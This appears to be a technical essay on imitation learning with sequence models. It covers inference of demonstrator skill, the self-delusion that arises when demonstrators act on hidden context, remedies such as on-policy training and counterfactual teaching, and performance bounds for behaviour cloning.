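Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of games by two players. The strong player blunders on 2% of moves and the weak player on 10%, independently from move to move. Before the first move, the predicted blunder rate is ½ × 2% + ½ × 10% = 6%.

Now suppose the first ten moves include two blunders. The strong player produces such a record with probability 0.02² × 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.00034, and the weak player with probability 0.1² × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.00430. The equal starting weights cancel, so

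$$P(\text{weak} \mid h) = \frac{0.00430}{0.00034 + 0.00430} \approx 0.927,$$

and the predicted blunder rate for the next move is 0.073 × 2% + 0.927 × 10% ≈ 9.4%.

If all ten moves are clean, the two probabilities are 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.817 and 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349. The weight on the weak player falls to about 0.30, and the predicted rate to about 4.4%.

Blunders are much stronger evidence than clean moves in this example. One blunder multiplies the odds that the player is weak by 0.10/0.02 = 5, while one clean move multiplies them by 0.90/0.98 ≈ 0.92. It takes about 19 clean moves to cancel one blunder.

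### Sampling a whole game

To act, the predictor samples a move from its own prediction, adds the move to the history and predicts again. A setting called *temperature* controls this sampling. At temperature 1, the predictor samples from the learned distribution unchanged, and at values near 0 it nearly always picks the most probable move.

At temperature 1, the ideal predictor reproduces whole episodes of the mixture policy with the right frequencies. To see why, write $M_t = \sum_i w_i \prod_{k \le t} \pi_i(a_k \mid h_k)$, with $M_0 = 1$. Substituting the posterior into the prediction formula gives $P(a_t \mid h_t) = M_t / M_{t-1}$. When these fractions are multiplied over an episode of H steps, everything except the last numerator cancels:

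$$\prod_{t=1}^{H} P(a_t \mid h_t) = M_H = \sum_i w_i \prod_{t=1}^{H} \pi_i(a_t \mid h_t).$$

The right-hand side is the probability of the same actions if we draw one demonstrator at the start and follow them to the end.

A clone without memory matches only the pool's averages. If the board position gives no hint of who is playing, the clone has a 6% chance of blundering on each move, so only about 8% of its 40-move games are free of blunders. In the pool, 23% of such games are, because the strong player produces nearly all of them. The ideal sequence model matches both the 6% blunder rate and the 23% share of blunder-free games.

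A sequence model infers which demonstrator it is continuing by treating its own moves as evidence. Suppose it is trained on equal numbers of games from a weak player, who blunders on 10% of moves, and a strong player, who blunders on 2%. The model then blunders on its first move 6% of the time. When it does, the weight it gives the weak player rises from 1/2 to 5/6, and its chance of blundering on the next move rises to 8.7%. It is now likely to play weakly for the rest of the game. This matches the training data, where five out of six games that open with a blunder are the weak player's. In effect, the model samples its demonstrator gradually, through its own early moves, instead of all at once before the game.

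The argument holds when demonstrators differ only in skill or style. It fails when they act on facts hidden from the imitator, because the imitator would then treat an action it invented as evidence about the world. The argument also requires that the history come from the ideal predictor. A real network imitates imperfectly, so it sometimes makes a mistake its demonstrators would not have made. If it does so while playing as the strong player, the odds still shift fivefold towards the weak one. Errors can then compound even if every position is familiar, whereas a car's errors compound because it drifts into unfamiliar views. A person can cause the same shift by giving a code model a file full of mistakes to continue.

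Asking a model to imitate successful players causes a different problem. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, illustrate it with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. The recorded players all choose at random. When asked to continue as a winner would, the model starts with a heart two thirds of the time, because only a quarter of the random players who started with a diamond went on to win. Yet after a diamond, the same model would choose two more diamonds and win for certain, so its first choice is based on the recorded players' later choices instead of its own.

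### Estimates of skill inside a chess model

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, studied whether trained networks estimate who is playing. Karvonen trained two small transformers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess to predict the next character in the list of moves. The input did not include the players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength.

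Karvonen then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activations as input, to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network and 69.3% of the time on the same network with random weights. The moves themselves contain evidence of skill, some of which remains in the activations of an untrained network, so training accounts for the 21-point difference.

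A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Karvonen averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added the resulting "skill vector" to the network as it played. Each result covers 5,000 games against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, with a draw counting as half a win.

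| Start of the game | Win rate, network unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The second row is similar to the early blunder example. Random moves resemble very poor play, and the probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. Adding the skill vector recovered about half of the lost win rate without changing any moves in the record, so the network could evidently have played better than it did.

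The other half may have little to do with skill estimates. Twenty random moves lead to positions unlike those in human games, and the network may play such positions badly. The test is also extreme, since even weak players don't move at random. Karvonen did not measure whether one ordinary blunder shifts the network's play by the amount Bayes' rule requires. So the experiment gives good evidence that the network estimates skill and acts on the estimate, but it doesn't show how closely the estimate follows Bayes' rule.

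Zhang and colleagues also trained chess models without ratings. They plotted one model's internal representations in two dimensions and report that the plot reflects the players' identities as well as who is winning. This is weaker evidence, because a plot has no accuracy score and they did not alter the representation to see whether play changed. Developers who have ratings can make most of this inference unnecessary by including them in the input. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) does this by placing both players' ratings before the moves.

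### Worse code after buggy code

Programmers differ in skill too, and a file usually shows how careful its author was. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a language model that OpenAI trained further on public code from GitHub. The researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a loop that stops one step early, for each of 30 short programming problems. They then gave Codex three solved problems, followed by a different one to solve. The three solutions were either all correct or all buggy.

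Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing the model to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. The researchers thought that unfamiliarity with the buggy prompts was unlikely to explain much of the gap, since GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common mistakes.

*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, explains the result as imitation, since buggy code in the training data is more likely than clean code to precede further bugs. Larger versions of Codex still wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy prompts. The posterior formula can account for both trends if a larger network is better at inferring what kind of author it is continuing and also better at writing what a good author would write.

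Some failures on buggy code need another explanation. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested models on completing functions that already contained a potential bug. On one benchmark, the share of first attempts that worked fell from 41.1–54.9%, depending on the model, to 0.5–3.1%. This drop is weak evidence that the models inferred an unskilled programmer, because a normal continuation of a broken function is usually broken too. Even a model imitating an excellent programmer would have to notice the problem and work around it.

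Memorisation is another possible cause. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) describes how GPT-3.5, asked to complete code with a known history of bugs, wrote the original faulty line. Training data often contains both old and corrected versions of a program, so a model can reproduce a particular bug without inferring the programmer's skill.

### Inference or copying

A sequence model can also use its history more crudely, by repeating its last action. Suppose a driver brakes at a red light for 30 seconds and the computer records five decisions per second. Of the 150 decisions to brake, 149 are followed by another. A model that ignores the light and gives "same again" a probability of 149/150 has an average log loss of only about 0.04 per decision, so learning what the light means would reduce the loss very little. On the road, this model waits 30 seconds on average, regardless of the light's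 colour, and at a sampling temperature near 0 it never moves off.

An ideal predictor uses its past actions to help infer who is driving, but it still predicts the next action from that driver's policy for the current situation. Every driver in the pool moves off when the light turns green, so the ideal predictor does too. To test a robot's model directly, one can keep the recorded past actions fixed and change only the camera image. If the next action hardly changes when the light turns green, the model is copying past actions.

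With text, researchers can design tests in which copying doesn't help. The Codex experiment did this in part. The model had no buggy solution to the new problem to copy, but it could still have picked up a habit, such as ending loops too early. Karvonen's skill vector is a cleaner test because play improved even though the moves available to copy stayed the same.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which old answers are also of little use. The model receives a list of words with integer values and, at each turn, adds the value of one word to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. They counted a new answer as correct if it followed from the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so that an earlier mistake would not count twice. The more errors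 the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3, which were almost perfect at that turn after an error-free history, did worse after a history with errors.

The researchers suggest that the model drifts towards a personality that makes errors, which resembles the inference in the chess example. The model could instead be inferring that the task isn't ordinary addition. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, although either would involve inference rather than just repetition.

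Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before answering showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. They had also been trained with reinforcement learning, which Sinha and colleagues point out can push a model towards succeeding at the task and away from producing the most likely continuation.

Reasoning protects a model less when the faulty text is about the problem the model has to solve. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, showed reasoning models an incorrect draft solution and told them to check it before writing their own. On competition problems from 2024, accuracy fell from 51.9% to 17.5% for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, but only from 88.8% to 88.1% for GPT-5.

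The researchers then used a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, because they could draw each solution as a tree and measure how much two trees differ. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without one, even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong. If the model had inferred that the demonstrator lacked skill, it would be expected to make more mistakes, but not to produce solutions that particularly resembled the draft. The resemblance suggests that the model was copying a line of reasoning rather than the last action.

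Current coding agents, which explore and edit a code base on their own, still write worse code when the surrounding code is bad. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks and varied only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project. All five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure. The average gap was 35.4% in 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. In 96 tasks that involved adding a new web application to a project, the share of correct and secure results was on average 3.4% lower with insecure existing applications than with none.

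Sun and colleagues also tried neighbours whose security flaws could not occur in the new application. A model that inferred a careless author should become less careful in general, whereas a model that copied would have nothing relevant to copy. The irrelevant flaws made little difference. When asked to explain their insecure code, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere. The researchers conclude that the agents use existing vulnerabilities as templates.

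Copying is probably the better explanation here too, but the test with irrelevant flaws is not very sensitive. Even relevant flaws reduced performance by only 3.4% in the web tasks, so a general loss of care could exist but be too small to detect. The agents' explanations are also weak evidence of what caused their choices.

An earlier experiment in *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, used a sample of 200 vulnerable functions for which corrected versions existed. Models shown the corrected versions reproduced vulnerabilities no less often than models shown the vulnerable ones, so surrounding code doesn't affect every model and task in the same way.

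These recent results are weaker evidence about pure imitation than the Codex experiment, because today's coding agents have had substantial further training after next-token prediction. That training may have weakened their tendency to match an author's skill but not their tendency to follow nearby code.

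## Demonstrators who know something the imitator cannot see

Treating its own actions as evidence helps a sequence model when demonstrators differ only in skill or style, but misleads it when they acted on *hidden context*, a fact about the situation that they could see and the imitator can't. The imitator picks an action without knowing this fact, then treats its own choice as evidence about it. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this *self-delusion* in *Shaking the foundations*.

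### A prize and a frog

The smallest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, and either arrangement is equally likely. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The recordings include the demonstrator's choice and what was in the opened box, but not what the demonstrator knew. Half of them therefore read "box 1, prize", the other half read "box 2, prize", and none contains a frog.

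A sequence model trained on these recordings opens each box half of the time, which is the best it can do. Suppose it opens box 1, and write θ for the box that holds the prize. If the model treats its own choice as it would treat the demonstrator's, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0} = 1,$$

so it predicts a prize with certainty. It would be just as certain after opening box 2. But a blind choice reveals nothing about where the prize is, so the correct probability is still ½, and half of the time the model finds a frog.

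The two answers come from two different operations, conditioning and intervening. *Conditioning* on an action means looking only at the cases in which that action occurred. *Intervening*, written do(a), means asking what happens when someone sets the action from outside, regardless of what normally causes it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a lawn sprinkler whose running time depends on the season. A farmer can infer something about the season from seeing the sprinkler run for ten minutes, but not from turning it on for ten minutes, although the pavement gets equally wet in both cases.

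In the calculation, intervening deletes the factor that describes how the action depends on its usual causes. For the boxes, this factor is the demonstrator's rule P(a | θ), and without it

$$P(\theta = 1 \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 1)) = \frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12} = \tfrac12.$$

The same deletion works over a whole episode. If $o_k$ is the environment's response to action $a_k$, the two posteriors are

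$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta) \prod_k \pi(a_k \mid \theta, h_k)\, P(o_k \mid \theta, h_k, a_k),$$

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta) \prod_k P(o_k \mid \theta, h_k, a_k).$$

An imitator using the second formula learns from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it chose them. Training on recordings leads to the first formula because the demonstrator took every recorded action. A larger model or more recordings would not change this, since the first formula is the correct one for predicting the demonstrator.

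### Knowledge and habit

The chess example also used the first formula, with θ standing for the player, and there it was the right one to act on. A player's identity affects only the moves, so an imitator that starts and continues like the weak player makes no false prediction about the board. Intervening would do harm in such cases, because without the action factors the weights on drivers A and B would stay at ½ and the imitator would choose a side afresh at every traffic island, like the clone without memory.

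The recordings may not show which case applies. Suppose that both boxes always hold a prize, and that half of the demonstrators prefer box 1 and the other half box 2. The recordings would be identical to the earlier ones, but the model would now be right to be certain of a prize. Ortega and colleagues conclude that demonstrations alone can't, in general, teach an imitator to avoid self-delusion, even if the dataset contains every possible sequence. An assumption about what the demonstrators knew is also needed.

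Pooled human data contain many such gaps in knowledge. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) treats a text corpus as the output of many people, each with their own observations, beliefs and aims. The text usually doesn't record what those people had seen. For example, someone who names the author of a research paper has usually looked at the paper. Douglas and colleagues describe a language model that has not learned the author's name and guesses "Maxwell". It then continues as if it had looked at the paper, and repeats the invented name with more confidence.

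In teleoperation, where a person steers a robot remotely, the hidden context may be something the operator noticed earlier. *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (2026) gives the example of an object whose weight is off-centre. Lifting it once reveals the imbalance, which helps the operator put it down and choose a better grasp. The operator remembers the first lift, but a policy given only the last few frames has no record of it. If the policy then picks a grasp at random, conditioning on that grasp makes it look like evidence about where the weight is.

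### A slot machine with five arms

An imitator that acts repeatedly could in principle discover the hidden fact itself. One simple test is the *multi-armed bandit*, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several arms and sees whether it pays out. In Ortega and colleagues' version, the best of five arms pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%.

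They simulated three runs of 20 rounds for each kind of imitator. All three intervening imitators ended up pulling mostly the best arm. Of the conditioning imitators, one found the best arm and two settled on a wrong one. One of those two pulled its wrong arm in 19 of the 20 rounds, although that arm gave a reward only five times.

The conditioning imitator stuck with its arm despite bad results because even a pull that pays nothing doubles the odds that this arm, rather than any given other, is the best. The pull itself multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and the failure to pay multiplies them by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3.

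Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, varied how often the demonstrator errs and how often the feedback is wrong. They ran each setting 100 times for 2,000 rounds. The intervening imitator matched the demonstrator whenever the feedback contained any information. The conditioning imitator matched it in some settings, but in others it kept pulling its first arm, which the researchers call *latching*, and did no better than chance. The boundaries between the two outcomes were sharp.

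We can work out roughly where the boundary lies for the demonstrator above. Suppose the imitator has almost settled on a wrong arm, so it pulls that arm 60% of the time and the best arm 10%. Its own pulls raise the log odds of the wrong arm over the best by (0.6 − 0.1) ln 6 ≈ 0.90 per round on average. If the feedback is wrong with probability ε, it lowers them by

$$0.7\,(1 - 2\varepsilon)\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

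At ε = 0.25, as in the simulated runs, the feedback subtracts only 0.38, so the imitator becomes more confident in the wrong arm. At ε = 0.10 it subtracts 1.23, and the imitator eventually abandons that arm. The two effects balance at ε of about 0.14, so a small change in the quality of the feedback can determine whether the imitator recovers. Recovery is easier when the demonstrator makes more errors, as Swamy and colleagues also found, because each pull is then weaker evidence.

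As a remedy, they propose *on-policy* training, which uses episodes that the imitator itself produces. The imitator, which lacks the context, chose the actions in those episodes, so the data no longer contain the false link between action and context. They prove that the imitator's average reward per step approaches the demonstrator's as episodes get longer, under three main conditions. The history must eventually reveal the context, early mistakes must be recoverable, and the policy class must be able to express the behaviour that the imitator needs once it has identified the context. Their bound for offline cloning instead adds up the errors from the whole episode, and they construct problems in which early errors do that much damage. The positive result does not cover the two-box game because that game ends after one choice.

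### When history makes an imitator worse

Swamy and colleagues also tested two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, which were rewarded for keeping to a target speed that changed between episodes. The demonstrating program had the target speed as an input. HalfCheetah's imitator received only a signal that it was above or below the target speed, and Ant's imitator received the target at step 200. Behaviour cloning from the last five time steps scored lower on average than cloning from the current state alone. With DAgger's interactive labels, adding history caused no sharp decline and eventually made the predicted actions more accurate.

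This fits self-delusion but isn't strong evidence for it. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, found that history can hurt even where self-delusion should not occur. They trained imitators on an endless supply of fresh demonstrations from programs that moved a simulated robot arm in a human-like way. Imitators that also received the previous 24 states predicted the demonstrations better but could perform worse. The hidden element was mainly a randomly drawn plan for the task, such as which grasping angle or path to use. That is a difference in style, so an ideal sequence model should have benefited from the history.

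Park and Levine suggest that the imitator may copy its previous action, or that longer inputs may be more likely to be unfamiliar, but they do not settle the question. Either could also explain the results with the running robots. The bandit is cleaner evidence because its two imitators are exact formulas that differ only in the action factor.

Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026) report in *BPP* that most high-performing robot policies use only the current observation, and that adding history often makes them worse. Such policies can't rely on their own past actions, but they also can't use the past to discover hidden context.

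### Retraining on the imitator's own games

Douglas and colleagues tested whether a model can unlearn self-delusion without a demonstrator's help. In their game, a player tries to open a 15-switch padlock by flipping one switch at a time. The code's first ten settings are the same in every game, and the last five vary at random. The demonstrators know the whole code, so they flip only the switches they need, and the padlock opens. A small transformer trained on these games could learn the first ten settings but not the last five, yet it predicted that the padlock would open after its guesses.

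The researchers then let the model play, labelled the games where it didn't find the code as failures, and trained it further on the results. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions of success and the true chances fell from 1.39 to 0.18. In the model's own games, its guesses are independent of the unknown settings, so conditioning on a guess now gives the same answer as intervening.

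However, the model's success rate barely rose, from 16.3% to 17.1%. Retraining corrected its predictions but did not give it the missing settings or make it much better at searching for them. The original demonstrations were still valuable, since a model trained only on random play succeeded in 0.05% of games.

The same paper applies retraining to the three-card game, in which a model asked to play like a winner starts with a heart too often. Douglas and colleagues call the mismatch between the later moves the model predicts and those it would make *predictor-policy incoherence*. They prove that repeatedly training a model on its own winning games leads to an optimal policy if every action has a nonzero probability at the start.

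In the card game, after the first round of conditioning on a win, the model starts with a diamond with probability 1/3. It then always follows a diamond with two more, so starting with a diamond wins every time, while starting with a heart wins only half the time. Each further round doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9.

They also trained a model on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and asked it to win against a random opponent. Counting draws as half a win, its score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining. Their measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. The theorem guarantees a decline only in the limit, so the rise does not contradict it, but it is harder to attribute the better play to greater coherence.

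### Tests on recent language models

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Gemma 2 models on ten-armed bandits, using histories that repeated one action up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even when its reward was low, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time. The researchers think supervised pre-training probably caused this. The behaviour resembles latching, but they generated the histories with a random policy, and simple copying would give the same result. The larger model had a different weakness, which was that it favoured the best arm it had found so far and left many others untried.

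*When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models on bandits by imitation and by reinforcement learning. The trained models performed about as well as standard bandit algorithms, including in games six times longer than those in training. Some of them imitated UCB, an algorithm that uses only past pulls and payouts. The imitator sees the same information, so theory predicts no self-delusion. Yet the trained models were more likely than the pre-trained ones to stop exploring too early, so stopping early is not enough to show that a demonstrator used information hidden from the imitator.

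A more direct test would compare how a model treats its own guess with how it treats the same statement from an informed user. An ideal imitator would become more confident that Maxwell wrote the paper if a knowledgeable user said so, but not if it had guessed the name itself. Neither experiment makes this comparison, so the evidence that self-delusion causes current language models to invent facts is mostly theoretical.

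### What the remedies need

Training on the imitator's own actions requires an environment that returns their true outcomes. The padlock had to stay shut when the model guessed wrong, and the training data had to include that failure. Training on text without such outcomes can make matters worse. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's output enters a training corpus as ordinary text, learning from it only confirms the model's delusions.

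Another remedy is to get labels from a demonstrator who knows the hidden fact, which Ortega and colleagues call *counterfactual teaching*. The imitator acts and the environment responds to that action. The demonstrator then supplies the action they would have taken, and the log loss applies to the demonstrator's action. This resembles DAgger, but DAgger mainly corrects errors in unfamiliar states, which an imitator with perfect predictions would not make. Counterfactual teaching addresses self-delusion, which persists however good the predictions are. Self-delusion may explain why Gawas and colleagues found interactive correction useful mainly when the demonstrating program had information that the imitator lacked.

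A demonstrator who can answer at every step is expensive, so language-model researchers now use a substitute called *on-policy self-distillation*. One copy of a model, the student, writes a solution. Another copy, the teacher, has the reference solution in its prompt and supplies its probabilities for each next token as labels. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a teacher with 1.7 billion parameters reached a correct answer from 77% of the student's failed partial solutions, compared with 37% for the student. When the teacher was given an unrelated reference solution, its rate fell to 32%, so its advantage came from information that the student will not have.

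The same paper proves that the best the student can do is match the teacher's average prediction over all the contexts that fit what the student sees. With the two boxes, this average gives each box a probability of one half, which correctly reflects the student's uncertainty but doesn't help the student find the prize.

Averaging can remove useful guidance. *PAST* (2026) considers a task that accepts a string of T binary digits only if all the digits are equal. The teacher knows one random digit in advance and recommends it at every position, so it always succeeds when it writes the string itself. But when the student writes the string, the recommended digit at each position is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the student has written so far. The labels therefore average to half 0 and half 1, and the student continues to choose at random. For T = 10, it succeeds in 2 of 1,024 attempts.

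Plain cloning of the teacher's strings would solve this task completely, because the imitator would pick a first digit at random and then repeat it. Both strings are acceptable, so the hidden digit is a matter of habit, and the imitator is right to treat its own first choice as evidence of that digit. On-policy labels from an informed teacher are therefore not a safe default for every kind of hidden variable.

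Demonstrators who know more than the imitator may also teach the wrong way of working. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) describes tests in which giving the teacher privileged information reduced the performance of reasoning models by up to 17% in relative terms. Its explanation is that a teacher who already knows the answer stops hesitating, while a student without it still needs to consider alternatives.

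The most direct remedy is to give the imitator the missing context, such as by putting the research paper in the prompt. *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this is impractical in general because so much of what people know in an interaction is implicit. If the developers forget to include something, the model guesses without warning. For robots, the missing fact may already be in the recording, but *Workspace Models* (2026) notes that long histories need a lot of data and can lead the model to use irrelevant cues. Sobol Mark and colleagues instead use a vision-language model to select the few past frames that matter, such as those showing an important event.

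If nobody can add the context, query the demonstrator or let the imitator practise, solving the problem requires further assumptions. Ortega and colleagues considered this offline case an open problem in 2021. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, derived an offline algorithm for demonstrators who see part of what the dataset leaves out, with guarantees that depend on the structure of the hidden variables. This is progress on a restricted version of the problem, because that structure is seldom known when the data come from a large pool of unknown people.

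The remedies are not always necessary. Ortega and colleagues concede that self-delusion has little effect when observations reveal most of the hidden context. Suppose the imitator hears a croak before choosing, and the sound indicates the correct box with probability q. The average gap between the belief about the prize it would reach by conditioning and the one it would reach by intervening is then 2q(1 − q). This gap is 0.5 when the sound carries no information, but only about 0.02 when q = 0.99. A long prompt may reveal the context just as well. The gap stays large when someone asks who wrote an obscure paper without supplying a copy.

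## What the performance guarantees say for one demonstrator and for many

If the imitator sees everything its demonstrators saw, self-delusion is not a concern, and theorists can bound the *shortfall* J(π\*) − J(π̂), the demonstrator's average return minus the imitator's. The bound depends on the number of trajectories n, the horizon H, the maximum return R and the number of policies |Π| in the class. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ allows for an unlucky set of demonstrations. The policy π\*, with which the imitator is compared, is called the *comparator*. In classical cloning, the comparator is the one demonstrator. Pooling demonstrations from many people replaces that demonstrator with an average over people, and can also make the shortfall shrink more slowly as data is added.

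### The classical bound and its revision

Suppose a clone disagrees with the demonstrator on a fraction ε of the demonstrator's steps. Over H steps, the probability of at least one error is at most εH. After the first error the clone may be in unfamiliar states for the rest of the episode, and in the worst case it loses the whole return R. The shortfall is therefore at most about RHε. Supervised learning with a finite policy class reduces ε to roughly log(|Π|/δ)/n, so

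$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim RH\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". If each step can earn one point, R equals H and the bound grows with H².

Foster and colleagues explain that neither step of this argument can be improved in general. For the first step they cite Ross and Bagnell, who showed in 2010 that errors can lower performance this much even in problems with only three states. The natural conclusion seemed to be that cloning from recordings is inherently bad at long tasks, and that interactive methods such as DAgger were the solution.

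For a deterministic demonstrator, this conclusion turned out to be too pessimistic. Foster and colleagues count wrong trajectories instead of wrong steps. Let q be the probability that a policy disagrees with the demonstrator at least once during an episode. The argument is shortest when every policy in Π is deterministic too. Log loss is infinite for a policy that rules out a recorded action, so the clone must match all n recorded trajectories. A policy does this with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). Summing this bound over all |Π| policies shows that the chance of any policy with q above log(|Π|/δ)/n matching every trajectory is at most δ.

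So far, q is the probability that the clone would disagree with the demonstrator at some point in an episode where the demonstrator chooses the actions. The clone's return depends on the probability of a disagreement when the clone chooses them. The two probabilities are equal because, until the first disagreement, both take the same actions and so reach the same states equally often. An episode without a disagreement has the same return either way, and disagreements lower an episode's return by at most R in total. The shortfall is therefore at most R log(|Π|/δ)/n, with no factor of H.

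The classical argument gives a bound that is too large by a factor of H because it combines two worst cases that can't occur together here. The clone's error rate per step reaches q only if it is wrong at every step of its bad trajectories, but multiplying that rate by RH gives the true drop in reward only if it errs just once in each bad trajectory.

Foster and colleagues' theorem also allows stochastic policies in Π, provided the demonstrator is deterministic. It measures the gap between two policies by the squared *Hellinger distance* between their distributions over whole trajectories τ,

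$$D^2(P, Q) = \sum_\tau \left(\sqrt{P(\tau)} - \sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right)^2,$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no trajectory in common. Minimising log loss keeps D² below 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. For a deterministic demonstrator the shortfall is at most 4R·D², and the final bound is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With R = 1, 1,000 candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the shortfall is at most about 0.085.

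The bound can still grow with the horizon if |Π| does. Suppose the learner chooses a separate policy from 1,000 candidates for each of the 3,000 decisions in the ten-minute drive. Then Π contains 1,000^3,000 combinations, log|Π| is about 20,700, and the bound rises to about 166, which is useless when the return can't exceed 1. Foster and colleagues point out that nearly all practical imitators avoid this by using the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does for every token. A task may still become harder to represent as it gets longer. In the researchers' experiments with neural networks as demonstrators, lengthening a simulated walking task or an Atari game did not noticeably increase the shortfall, but lengthening a task that required closing brackets in the right order did. They think this is because longer bracket strings need a more complex policy, and the weights of the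 demonstrating network support that explanation.

Interactive correction can't improve on the new bound in general. Foster and colleagues construct problems with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every algorithm, interactive or not, falls short of the demonstrator by at least a constant times H/n when each step can earn a point. DAgger still has an advantage if each step has its own parameters. It may also help when Π doesn't contain the demonstrator, a case the theorem excludes. The linear controller in the kart game probably could not reproduce a human's steering exactly, so its success with DAgger doesn't contradict the result.

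These bounds are more useful for showing how error scales than for predicting a real system's score. A network's log|Π| is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so a model with a billion parameters would need an enormous number of trajectories before the bound fell below R.

### A demonstrator who acts at random

A single recording can rule out a wrong model of a deterministic demonstrator. But if the demonstrator turns left 50% of the time, no single recording can rule out a model that turns left 52% of the time. The learner has to estimate frequencies, and the error in those estimates shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the number of recordings.

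The bound for stochastic demonstrators therefore contains a variance. Let V(s) be the return that the demonstrator can still expect in state s before choosing an action, and Q(s, a) the return to expect once the choice is a. Foster and colleagues define

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb E\big[(V_h(s_h) - Q_h(s_h, a_h))^2\big],$$

which measures how much the return depends on the demonstrator's own random choices. Despite the sum over H steps, σ² is never larger than the variance of the total return. Their bound, combined with the earlier limit on D², is

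$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \sqrt{\frac{12\,\sigma^2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + O\!\left(\frac{R \log n \,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

If σ² is zero, only the second term remains, and it matches the deterministic bound up to constants and a factor of log n. Otherwise, the first term dominates when n is large.

No algorithm can remove the slow term. For tasks that can earn a point at each step and any variance limit σ² between H and H², Foster and colleagues construct a problem with three states and two candidate policies where every algorithm, including interactive ones, has at least a one-in-eight chance of falling short of the demonstrator by a constant times √(σ²/n). With the largest variance, learning anything useful takes a number of trajectories proportional to H², even if all steps share parameters, so the quadratic dependence that disappeared for deterministic demonstrators remains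 for some stochastic ones.

### Applying the bound to a pool

The theorem concerns one stochastic policy, so applying it to a pool of demonstrators takes a further step. The derivation below starts from the theorem but does not appear in Foster and colleagues' paper.

If the state includes the whole history of the episode, the mixture policy is an ordinary stochastic policy, and the sequence model's prediction formula gives its action probabilities. Each recorded trajectory is a sample from this policy, so a pool of deterministic demonstrators counts as a single stochastic demonstrator.

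Suppose that two deterministic drivers each supply half of the trajectories, and that driver A always earns a return of 1 and driver B always earns 0. They act alike up to some point, where the expected return is V = ½. Once their actions differ, we can tell from the history who is driving, and Q becomes 1 or 0. Q and V differ by ½ in either case, and nothing after that depends on chance, so σ² = ¼. With R = 1, |Π| = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 as before, the two bounds compare as follows.

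| Trajectories | One deterministic demonstrator | Pool of A and B, leading term only |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.085 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.0085 | 0.054 |

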